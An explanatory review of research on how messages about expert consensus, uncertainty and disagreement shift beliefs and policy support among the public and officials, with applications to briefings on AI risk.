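But the same pattern can appear when the model is wrong. Suppose people who trust scientists give higher estimates of the consensus and also want more action, so that each extra point of perceived consensus goes with 0.1 points more support. A message then raises everyone's estimate by 10 points but changes nobody's support. The standard calculation still gives an indirect effect of 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, along with a direct effect of −1 point, for a total effect of zero.

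In this example, the indirect effect is an artefact of differences that existed before anyone read the message. Rode's experiment could have this problem because it measured attitudes only once. The 2015 and 2019 experiments measured them before and after, which removes stable differences in trust but not differences in how people respond to taking a survey. An official deciding whether to put a consensus message in a briefing needs to know the total effect, which takes a very large sample to detect.

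A different objection is that participants may just repeat the 97% figure they read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint, finds that consensus messages reduce misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% reflects memory or a wish to please the experimenter. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their personal beliefs slightly more than those who gave another number, the opposite of what one would expect if they were only repeating the figure.

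### A test in 27 countries

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 participants. About a third read a control message. Another third read the classic message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The rest read an updated version, which also said that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis.

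Before reading anything, participants underestimated the 97% consensus by 12 points on average. The table shows, in standard deviations, how participants who read the classic message then differed from the control group.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
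| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The effects are smaller for beliefs further removed from the message, as the gateway model predicts. For support, the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had a positive one, which Većkalov and colleagues call weak evidence. A tiny effect is still possible, because by the sample-size formula used earlier, a comparison of 7,000 people has 80% power only for effects of about 0.07 or more. The researchers say they did not test the gateway pathway itself, because they did not measure all the beliefs before participants saw the message.

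These results agree with earlier research. Meta-analyses cited in the same paper found that consensus messages had an average effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus and around 0.1 on people's own beliefs and worry. One, which also covered other climate messages, found no effect on support for public action.

The updated message did not increase worry, support or belief in a climate crisis any more than the classic one. Participants' estimates of how many experts see a crisis already had an average error of only 4 percentage points, so the message had little to correct. Većkalov's team also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade people, since even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message. That would be a serious problem for most claims about AI risk, on which far fewer than 88% of experts agree.

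The samples were not representative. The researchers recruited participants online by convenience sampling, 68% had a university degree, and Lebanon had nine participants. The comparison between the message and control groups is still sound, but the average effect in each country's population could differ.

### Experts as evidence

In the gateway model, people use expert agreement mainly as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because a consensus is usually correct. In the Bayesian account, the effect of agreement depends on how probable the observed level of agreement would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

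Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim about AI is true, such as "current safety tests miss dangerous behaviour". The official also thinks that an expert will endorse a claim of this type with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and that experts make up their minds independently. Bayes' rule says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

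The official's initial odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

If 8 of 10 experts endorse the claim, the odds rise by a factor of 1.75⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 22, to about 9.4. The official's belief goes from 30% to about 90%.

If only 5 of 10 experts endorse the claim, the factor is 1.75⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.51, and belief falls to about 18%. An even split is evidence against the claim here because 50% is closer to the 40% of experts who would endorse a false claim than to the 70% who would endorse a true one. The result depends on what the official expects of experts. If an expert would endorse a true claim with probability 0.5 and a false one with probability 0.1, perhaps because experts are reluctant to endorse claims that sound alarmist, the same split would raise belief to about 99%.

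The ten experts may not be independent, however. They might have trained together or relied on the same paper. If the official thinks their ten opinions are worth only two independent ones, 8 out of 10 endorsements multiply the odds by 22^(2/10) ≈ 1.86, and belief rises to just 44%. In the AI surveys, for instance, the 272 Delphi panelists saw each other's answers, so they are not 272 independent pieces of evidence.

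The Bayesian account also explains why consensus messages work best on people who underestimate the consensus. An official who already knew that 8 in 10 experts endorsed the claim would have considered that in reaching 30%, so hearing it again should change nothing. In the 27-country experiment, participants who initially gave lower estimates of the consensus changed them more. So did those who trusted climate scientists less or leaned to the right, apparently because they had started further from 97%.

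### Learning about the experts

Agreement can also change what people think of the experts. Suppose the same official thinks there is an even chance that the field is captured, meaning each expert would endorse the claim with probability 0.95 whether or not it is true. If the field is not captured, the experts behave as before.

Hearing that 8 of 10 experts endorse the claim now raises the official's belief in it from 30% to about 61%, because two dissenters would be rather unusual in a captured field. Hearing that all ten endorse it raises belief only to 31%. Unanimity is so much more likely in a captured field that the official becomes 99% sure the field is captured, and the endorsements then carry almost no information about the claim. Without the possibility of capture, all ten endorsements would have raised belief to 99%. Someone who is suspicious of the experts can therefore reason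 correctly and still find a stronger consensus less persuasive.

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) looked for this type of inference in a survey of 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated how likely the claim was to be true and judged the scientists' skill (their ability to discern the truth) and bias (their tendency to express a view regardless of the evidence).

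Among the 847 people in the control group, who received no other information about scientists, each extra point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. So people took agreement as a sign of both skill and bias. Changes in how participants saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect on belief. This share is uncertain, since it was 40% and 9% in two further samples.

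Individual responses differed widely from the averages. For 26% of participants, more agreement reduced belief overall. When the imagined consensus rose from 97% to 99%, 54% reported lower belief than they had at 97%. Some of this is probably noise, since a person answering the same question five times on a 100-point scale can easily vary by a point or two. But Orchinik and colleagues found that changes in people's views of the scientists' skill predicted these drops, while demographic characteristics did not.

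Information about the scientists can also raise belief. In the same study, some participants first read a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised their belief by another 2.4 points at a given level of consensus. A briefing on AI might similarly include a sentence on how the experts reached their conclusion. One weakness of the design is that each person considered several imaginary levels of consensus in a row, which may have encouraged comparisons that people don't make when they read a single true figure.

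Suspicion may matter more for AI than for climate change because the public views AI scientists more negatively. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists had the worst ratings, largely because people doubted their prudence. If officials share these doubts, they might discount an AI scientist's reassurance more than a warning. They might also suspect that a company's researchers exaggerate the power of their own products. Nobody appears to have tested how either suspicion alters the effect of a consensus message about AI.

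### Why support for policy moves so little

Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, measured policy views and real-money donations as well as beliefs. In 2013 they surveyed 1,300 Americans in three groups. The first group read that, in a survey of US climate scientists, 94% agreed that global warming is under way and 88% agreed that human activity is accelerating it. The second read a vaguer message, that an "overwhelming majority" of scientists held these views. The third read neither message.

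The exact figures led people to rate the probability that warming was under way 6 percentage points higher, and the probability that humans were accelerating it 5 points higher. The vague message had no detectable effect on either belief. This suggests that a phrase like "most experts agree" may change beliefs less than a number does, although the researchers could not tell whether people found the vague message less credible or less informative.

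Neither message changed participants' views on whether the science was too uncertain to require immediate policy decisions, even though the message with exact figures addressed this question directly. It reported that only 9% of the scientists thought the science was too uncertain, while people in the control group guessed 32%. One explanation Deryugina and Shurchkov offer is that people trust climate scientists on the climate but not on policy, which also involves costs and ethics. An official could likewise accept AI researchers' assessment of a danger but ignore their opinion of a bill.

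Participants could also pledge part of a possible $50 prize to an organisation promoting energy efficiency. Those who read the exact figures pledged $0.78 more than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who read the vague message pledged $1.05 less, which was significant only at the 10% level.

Of the readers who saw the figures, 65% did not think the numbers accurately represented all scientists knowledgeable about climate change, mostly because they thought the scientists surveyed were unrepresentative. That doubt would be more justified for AI surveys, in which perhaps one in ten invited researchers replied. After six months, the estimated effects on the two main beliefs were about half their original size and no longer statistically significant. Only 747 people completed the follow-up, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 2,600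 to confirm an effect of that size on the belief that warming was under way.

Even a large change in belief might not change policy support, because an official may support a policy only when they think the risk is above some threshold. Suppose an official would vote for a reporting requirement if they thought the chance of a dangerous failure was above 5%, and for a ban on training larger models only if they thought it was above 95%. A consensus message that raises their estimate from 30% to 90% changes neither vote. It would change their position on a bill with a threshold between 30% and 90%, such as mandatory outside testing with a threshold of 50%. Large changes in belief could therefore produce small average changes in support across many people and policies, and a null result for general "support for action" could hide an effect on a particular bill.

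Reports of expert agreement do sometimes increase support. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found that telling people about the medical consensus on vaccines increased public support for them by 0.44 standard deviations. The control group had only 43 people, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Someone who learns that doctors agree a vaccine is safe has little else to decide before supporting it, whereas a climate policy also involves taxes, jobs and energy prices.

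Most AI bills are probably closer to climate policy in this respect, since legislators have to weigh the danger against innovation and competition with other countries. Partisan conflict could further weaken the link between belief and support. Officials may also respond differently from the public.

### Consensus about beneficial AI

The closest experiments on AI are the two in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in *Science Communication* in February 2026. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook applied the gateway model to messages reporting scientific agreement in favour of AI with social benefits. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that favours their hypothesis.

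The messages indirectly increased both outcomes, public support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. They raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and these were associated with more support. Hope has the role here that worry has in the climate version of the model.

The strength of these routes depended on collective scientific efficacy, which is how effectively people think scientists can work together. The route through hope was stronger among people who perceived high efficacy. This makes sense because agreement that AI could cure diseases is more hopeful if the scientists seem able to cooperate on it. The route through beliefs was stronger among people who perceived low efficacy, which is harder to explain. One possible explanation, based on the Bayesian account, is that agreement is better evidence when it comes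 from people who don't usually work well together, because they are less likely to have coordinated their views.

The experiments suggest that consensus messages can work through perceived consensus even on an AI topic, where the public hasn't spent years hearing an equivalent of the 97% figure. But the effects are indirect, so the same doubt applies to them as to Rode's. They don't by themselves establish that people who read the message ended up more supportive than people who didn't.

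They also can't show what a consensus about AI risk would do. People who read about benefits are asked to support something they may already like, while people who read about danger may be asked to accept restrictions and costs. Worry and hope can also affect policy differently. A worried reader might want less AI research, more research on safety, or a new law, and an average of "support for AI research" would combine the first two.

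News that experts agree on a danger could even leave officials less worried and less inclined to legislate, if they think scientists can cooperate well enough to solve the safety problem. It could also make them more willing to fund the scientists' work.

A further difficulty is that an accurate message about AI risk could make some officials more worried and others less. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. An official who had guessed that 30% of researchers held this view would revise the estimate upwards, but one who had guessed 80% would revise it downwards. The 97% climate message does not have this difficulty, because almost everyone who is wrong about the climate consensus underestimates it and an accurate figure can only raise their estimate.

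## What does a report of uncertainty or disagreement do?

Few claims about AI risk justify a figure like 97%, so an accurate briefing usually has to acknowledge some doubt. In experiments on the public, giving a numerical range around an estimate hardly affected trust in the people who produced it. Stating vaguely that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more, mainly in the figure itself. Reports of expert disagreement have had the worst results, often reducing belief in a claim and, in at least one study, support for policy, though these effects don't show that disagreement is a good reason to do less.

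### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed tests of technical uncertainty. In its first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. For unemployment, the control group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third group read the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

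Three more online experiments varied the width of the range, the wording and the topic. The table pools all four experiments and shows how much each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

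It is reasonable to trust a number slightly less after learning that it is imprecise. The verbal statement had a much larger effect, probably because a range limits how wrong the estimate could be, while "higher or lower" leaves readers to guess. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which verbal statements again lowered trust in the information more than ranges did, though only one found a loss of trust in the source. It advises communicators against replacing a known range with a general remark about uncertainty.

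Readers didn't notice the word "estimated", so "an estimated 10% chance" in a briefing probably has the same effect as "a 10% chance". Halving or doubling the range around a number also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people can't tell whether a range is wide without context. An official might not realise that a range of 0.1% to 10% for an AI risk is very wide.

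The same team also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered questions about the article, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations). It had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

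AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from these experiments that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is fine. That conclusion may not apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe, which have wide ranges and no agreed method behind them. The experiments used measurable facts about the past and present, mostly with narrow ranges, and they measured trust rather than support for any policy.

Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how technical uncertainty, expressed as ranges or probabilities, affects attitudes. Gustafson and Rice covered 48 articles with 68 experiments and reported only positive or null effects, although their table lists one exception, a fall in perceived expertise in a 1995 study of chemical hazards. But when Guo and colleagues pooled effect sizes, they found that technical uncertainty lowered attitudes by 0.15 standard deviations, slightly more than expert disagreement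 did.

Part of the explanation may be that Gustafson and Rice counted significant results. By the formula used earlier, a study needs about 1,400 people to detect an effect of 0.15, and most of the articles they reviewed on technical uncertainty had fewer than 1,000. The reviews also classify messages differently. Gustafson and Rice treat "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a gap in knowledge, while Guo and colleagues count it as technical uncertainty. The pooled figure may therefore include some of the negative effect of vague hedges.

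There is less dispute about whether communicating uncertainty affects trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026) and found no overall effect, with null results in 23 of the studies.

### When experts disagree

Gustafson and Rice found negative effects of expert disagreement in 17 of the 48 articles they reviewed and positive main effects in none. In five of the 17, the only negative effect was that readers thought the experts were less certain, which may simply mean that they understood the message. Others found changes in people's own beliefs, intentions or trust in the source.

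One possible reason why disagreement does more harm than other kinds of uncertainty is that people seem to prefer ambiguity to conflict, as Gustafson and Rice note. Another is that disagreement is direct evidence against a claim, since some qualified people reject it, whereas everyone can accept an estimate that has a range around it. A third is that if readers roughly average what experts think, hearing about dissenters moves the average.

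Saying "experts are divided" may affect readers differently from saying "nobody knows yet", even if both lead them to the same probability. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which half the experts said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. People found these experts less credible than experts who all agreed that the matter was uncertain. This resembles the earlier example of the united and split panels.

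The effect also varies by topic. In their 2019 experiment, Gustafson and Rice tested four kinds of uncertainty on a national US sample of 2,247 people. Only disagreement had significant negative effects, and only for climate change, not for machinery hazards or the labelling of genetically modified food. Their later review doesn't list AI among its topics, so it's unclear which of these three topics AI would resemble.

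Most of these experiments measured only beliefs or credibility. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, measured support for policy. They told members of the public that different shares of experts agreed, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, and reported that even modest dissent reduced support. According to Gustafson and Rice's review, their two experiments had 3,331 participants in total.

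This result seems to conflict with the consensus experiments in which support hardly changed. One difference is that the contrast here is much larger. In the experiment by Rode and colleagues, the 97% message raised people's average estimate of the consensus by only 5 points, whereas the gap between 60% and 98% is 38 points. A message may need to change perceived consensus by that much before its effect on support becomes visible.

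The average also combines opposite effects. According to Gustafson and Rice, more agreement increased support only among people who already trusted scientists, and decreased it among those with low trust, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion of collusion. The Bayesian example of a captured field produces a similar pattern. A briefing that admits some dissent might therefore be more persuasive to a legislator who distrusts scientists, though this is an inference from public opinion on environmental policy.

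### One quotation from each side

Readers can misjudge how much experts disagree even when they see the exact numbers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 402 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four claims. Two claims had strong support. For example, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards. The economists were split on the other two, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job (38% agreed that it would and 36% disagreed).

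Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read one comment from an economist on each side and knew the comments came from opposing sides. On the claims with strong support, those who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the claims where opinion was divided.

Participants were also more willing to say there was enough agreement to guide policy when the supporter's comment came first (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the opponent's came first (2.87). This finding needs replication, because the order of the comments had no effect on how much agreement participants perceived. Koehler asked whether there was enough agreement to guide policy, not whether participants favoured the policy.

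In a related experiment, Koehler showed people how many reviews of a film were positive, mixed and negative. Adding excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews made critics seem more divided than the counts alone did, while adding two typical excerpts made them seem more united. So the choice of whom to quote can change how much a group seems to agree, even when readers also see the counts.

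Legislative hearings often have this structure, with witnesses from opposing sides and perhaps a survey in the written evidence. If Koehler's results extend to legislators, opposing witnesses would do little to distort the debate over the chance of extinction, since experts are divided on it. They could do more harm on questions where experts agree more, such as whether AI safety research should expand. They might also hide the middle of the range, since a witness who puts the risk near zero and one who puts it at 50% leave out the views of most researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

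Telling people where most experts stand helps counter false balance, though Koehler's experiments show that it doesn't fully remove the effect. In research that Northwestern University reports, a statement emphasising the expert consensus on climate change led people to give less weight to deniers.

### Should disagreement mean less action?

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and fully prevents an AI accident that would cost 100. An official who wants the lowest expected cost should buy the safeguard if the chance of the accident is above 1%, because 1% of 100 is 1. The table shows what the official should do in four situations if they give each expert equal weight.

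| Experts' estimates | Average | Expected loss without the safeguard | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 | No |
| Half say 0.1%, half say 10% | 5.05% | 5.05 | Yes |
| All say 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.05 | Yes |
| Half say 0.1%, half say 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.50 | No |

An official who acted when experts agreed and waited when they disagreed would make the wrong decision in both of the first two cases. In this calculation, disagreement matters only if it changes the average estimate, which it can raise or lower. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 10%, the right decision is the same as if they all said 5.05%.

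The calculation assumes that the experts are forecasting the same event, that a loss of 100 is exactly 100 times as bad as a loss of 1, that the safeguard has no side effects and that the official must decide now. It also weights the optimists and pessimists equally, but the safeguard is still worth buying if the official gives the pessimists a weight of just over 9% and the optimists the rest.

The method of averaging matters more. Some people would take the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, so that a tenfold difference counts equally in either direction. For 0.1% and 10% it is 1%, so the official would be indifferent.

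If the decision can wait, disagreement is also a reason to investigate. Suppose a study could show which half of the experts is right, and no accident can happen in the meantime. The official would then buy the safeguard for 1 if the pessimists are right, and otherwise go without it and accept an expected loss of 0.1. The average cost is 0.55, compared with 1 for buying immediately, so the study is worth up to 0.45. If all the experts already agreed on 5.05%, a study that could only show which experts were right would be worth nothing.

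A serious objection is that probabilities like these may be too unreliable to average. Too few AI catastrophes have occurred to check whether events that experts give a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Extreme answers can also distort an average. If 99 experts say 0.5% and one says 60%, the average is about 1.1%, and a single person has changed the decision. Someone who thinks the high estimates come from speculation, or from people who entered the field because they were worried, has reason to give them much less weight than the others.

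But rejecting the average doesn't by itself favour inaction, because the official still needs some rule. If the rule is to avoid the worst outcome, the official would buy the safeguard, since losing 1 is better than losing 100. That rule would also justify buying it against a one-in-a-million risk, which is hard to defend. If the rule is that regulators must first prove a danger, the official wouldn't buy it, even if the pessimists were right. The choice between these rules depends on what experts know and also on values, such as who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

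The example also suggests that results on climate dissent may not apply to AI. In the climate experiments, people mostly start out thinking that scientists see a problem, so dissenters make the problem look smaller. An official who assumes that AI catastrophe is science fiction could instead see the risk as larger after learning that a quarter of AI researchers put it at 25% or more. Gustafson and Rice's review lists a precedent, a 2007 study of genetically modified food in which disagreement involving government agencies made people think the risk was higher.

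### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

If admitting disagreement sometimes reduces support, a briefer who wants a bill to pass may be tempted to write "experts agree" and leave out the dissent. This is misleading, and it could lose the official's trust if they later learn how divided experts are. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with the researcher Charlotte Dries, describes some experts' argument that health authorities made a similar mistake during the Covid pandemic by overstating their confidence, and that trust fell when the evidence shifted. The argument is plausible, but the fall in trust alone can't establish it because so much else happened during the pandemic.

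Experiments provide better evidence. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious announcement from a health authority that a new Covid vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions acknowledged uncertainty. They then measured trust in the authority when the finding changed, and concluded that communicating uncertainty protects against a loss of trust.

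*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues that also concerned Covid vaccines. Acknowledging uncertainty about how well the vaccines worked didn't necessarily reduce trust at first. When people then learned that the vaccines were less effective than they had heard, their trust in a government representative generally fell, but it fell less if the original message had acknowledged uncertainty.

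Acknowledging technical uncertainty may therefore involve little trade-off, because a caveat loses almost no trust at first and preserves some later. Disagreement is harder, since admitting it can reduce support immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that exaggerating the consensus makes a legislator 5 percentage points more likely to support today's AI bill, but that discovering the exaggeration makes the legislator 10 points less likely to support each of the next three AI bills. Exaggerating then loses more support than it gains, on average, if the chance of discovery is above one in six.

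The vaccine experiments don't provide any of these numbers, because they tested reactions to a finding that changed, not to a claim about how many experts agreed. For AI, the chance of discovery is probably high, because the expert surveys are public and a bill's opponents have good reason to quote the researchers who put the risk below 10%.

The vaccine messages failed because they reassured people and the news then got worse. An exaggerated warning about AI would more likely fail because nothing happened, and the exaggeration would be hard to recognise as an error. If experts give a catastrophe a 10% chance and it doesn't occur, their estimate may still have been right. But an official who heard only that "experts agree AI is dangerous" might conclude after a few quiet years that the experts were wrong.

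## Do policymakers change position when shown expert evidence?

In surveys, US state and local policymakers moved towards experts' conclusions by about half a point on a seven-point scale on two of three policies. But Danish politicians often misread data that conflicted with their political attitudes, which suggests that how evidence is presented to officials matters. These experiments were about subjects such as rent control and schools, not AI, and none compared telling officials that experts agree with telling them that experts disagree.

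### Needle exchanges, modified crops and rent control

The most direct test is *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), a survey of 690 elected officials, appointed officials and state legislative staff. CivicPulse, an organisation that surveys US officials, invited a random sample from its contact list. Democrats and Republicans each made up just under half of respondents.

The survey covered needle exchange programmes, which give drug users clean needles, a ban on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and rent control. Everyone read a short description of the policy that included a common objection, for example that some people think needle exchanges encourage drug use. A randomly chosen group also read what experts from several universities had concluded after examining the issue. The experts concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, GMO foods are safe to eat,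 and rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing.

Participants then guessed what percentage of the relevant researchers held this view and gave their own position on the policy. Lee calls the guess a factual belief, but it measures perceived consensus. The table converts the published results into percentages, using the midpoint of each answer band, and into points on the seven-point scale.

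| Policy | Perceived consensus without the message | Perceived consensus with it | Shift in position towards the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 64% | 72% | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| GMO ban | 65% | 72% | 0.5 points |
| Rent control | 48% | 59% | 0.5 points |

Each of the two half-point shifts is about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging from the published standard errors. In the 27-country climate experiment, the consensus message changed public support for action by only 0.02 standard deviations.

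Officials may be more open to experts than the public is, but Lee did not survey the public. The difference could also come from the questions asked, because someone who accepts that GMO food is safe has little else to decide, as with vaccines.

Even officials who had just read the experts' conclusion thought between 28% and 41% of researchers didn't share it. The message gave no figure for how many experts agreed, so officials had to guess. A message with a number might have moved them further, as it did in Deryugina and Shurchkov's climate experiment.

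To see how individual officials changed, Lee also had the control group read the same message after answering, and then answer again. Their positions moved by 0.2 to 0.4 points on average, and those who had initially opposed the experts' conclusion were not especially resistant to changing their positions. Supporters of rent control moved by about half a point, compared with a quarter of a point for officials who were neutral on it. This design shows who changed, but participants could see that the researchers had given them new information and repeated the question. Some may have changed their answers because they thought they should, or kept them to seem consistent.

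Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts*, re-ran Lee's published code and found the results "nearly perfectly replicable", with minor inconsistencies between the code and the article. This makes a serious calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a new sample of officials would respond the same way.

### Did party matter?

Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction and by similar amounts, and the difference in how far they moved was not significant for any of the three policies. The message therefore did little to narrow the gap between the parties. On needle exchanges and rent control, they started about 1.7 points apart, more than three times the message's largest average effect.

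Although the parties responded similarly, the study could have missed a difference between them. By the earlier power calculation, it could reliably detect a party difference only if it was at least 0.7 to 1 point, which is larger than the message's average effect. Officials who already hold the strongest possible position also have no room to move further. On rent control, the share of Republicans at that limit was 23% without the message and 40% with it, compared with 2% and 4% of Democrats. Because of this, Lee acknowledges that the data support the idea that officials are willing to learn from experts but can't rule out partisan bias.

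There are signs of that bias on rent control, where the economists' conclusion suits Republicans. In Lee's study, the message raised the share of officials who opposed the policy, however strongly, from 13% to 18% among Democrats and from 49% to 70% among Republicans. It therefore persuaded about 6% of the Democrats and 41% of the Republicans who were not already opposed.

Among the 70 officials who started out neutral on rent control, Republicans moved by about half a point and Democrats hardly moved, so the difference between the parties probably isn't just because more Republicans were neutral and therefore easy to persuade. It could be due to chance, since this group is small and Lee found no such difference on the other two policies. If it isn't, expert evidence persuades officials of both parties, but more easily when they like the conclusion.

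### Misreading data

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) found a much stronger bias when they asked politicians to interpret data themselves. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 took part. The survey first measured their attitudes to public and private provision of public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Councillors later saw a table showing how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and were asked which school performed better.

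The table had one correct answer, because 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. But it gave numbers of parents, not percentages, so councillors had to work out the rates to compare the schools. If, for example, 168 of 200 parents were satisfied with one school and 225 of 300 with the other, the second school would have more satisfied parents but a lower satisfaction rate.

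Some councillors saw the schools labelled "A" and "B", and others saw the same data with one school labelled public and the other private. A parallel experiment with different councillors used road maintenance instead of schools. With neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their political attitudes made no significant difference.

With the public and private labels, councillors' attitudes strongly affected whether they answered correctly. An estimated 84% to 98% of those whose attitudes most favoured the better performer got the answer right, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose attitudes were most opposed to the result. Guessing would have produced 50%, so at the low end these councillors were choosing the side they preferred rather than guessing. The first group also did better than councillors who saw neutral labels, presumably because some picked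 their favourite without working out the rates.

These percentages describe councillors at the extremes of the attitude scale, so the typical councillor was less biased. Attitudes had no statistically significant effect in one of the four comparisons, where the public road supplier did better.

All the councillors also took part in an experiment that tested whether more evidence would reduce the bias. They compared public and private rehabilitation centres using success rates for one, three or five types of injury. For every type, one provider succeeded about 83% of the time and the other about 75%, so the additional evidence always supported the same conclusion.

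Attitudes seemed to matter more when councillors saw more evidence, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected them to matter less. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one type of injury to 50 with five. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the result read it correctly more often, while accuracy changed little among those who disliked it.

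The increase was significant only in the comparison of five injuries with one, and only when the private provider did better, which is too little to conclude that more evidence backfires. More rows also meant more arithmetic, so the councillors may have been overloaded. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if more experts endorsed the same conclusion, which would give officials more reason to believe it without giving them more to calculate.

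The bias could have explanations other than motivated reasoning. Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way* points out that the councillors knew the data were fictitious and may have been sceptical of them. A councillor with good reason to think public schools are usually better might also combine that belief with the table, as the Bayesian account recommends. Baekgaard and colleagues think this less likely, because the question asked for a judgement based only on the information shown.

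### Are officials less biased than the public?

Baekgaard and colleagues gave 1,006 Danish citizens the same survey as the politicians and found that attitudes distorted both groups' answers by a similar amount, even though politicians handle policy information for a living. Citizens may have been slightly less biased, since their attitudes detectably affected their answers about schools but not about roads, and extra evidence did not detectably increase the effect of attitudes. But the two groups' results were too close to establish a difference.

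Lee, Nyhan, Reifler and Flynn had earlier found, in "More Accurate, but No Less Polarized", that US officials' factual beliefs were more accurate than the public's but no less divided by party. For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is 60%. If the average Democrat in the public says 30% and the average Republican 50%, while the averages for officials are 50% and 70%, officials are closer to the truth overall but their parties are just as far apart.

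Politicians may be harder to correct than the public. Christensen and Moynihan tested whether having to justify an evaluation would make people judge policy information more carefully. Politicians who had to justify their evaluation relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information. Politicians also resisted attempts to reduce bias more than the public did. Legislators regularly have to defend their votes in public, so a survey that asks for no justification may make them look more open to evidence than they are at work.

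### Strong evidence and large effects

Officials might respond to evidence regardless of its quality. The 2025 Good Authority article *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how Daniel Bergan and three colleagues tested this with 232 elected local policymakers, including mayors, council members and school board officials. The test covered two policies that liberals tend to favour, cash assistance and rent control, and two that conservatives tend to favour, stand-your-ground laws and a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence.

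For two of the four policies, each official saw either strong or weak evidence in favour, all from real sources. For cash assistance, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews finding that such aid is not associated with people working less, and the weak evidence came from a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, twice the largest effect in Lee's survey, while weak evidence barely changed support.

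Ideology had no consistent effect on how convincing officials found the evidence. Conservatives rated even the strong evidence for cash assistance as less convincing, but ideology seemed to make little difference for focused deterrence and stand-your-ground laws. Only about 58 of the 232 participants saw the strong evidence for any one policy, so the comparison between liberals and conservatives had only a few dozen people on each side and could easily have missed a real difference.

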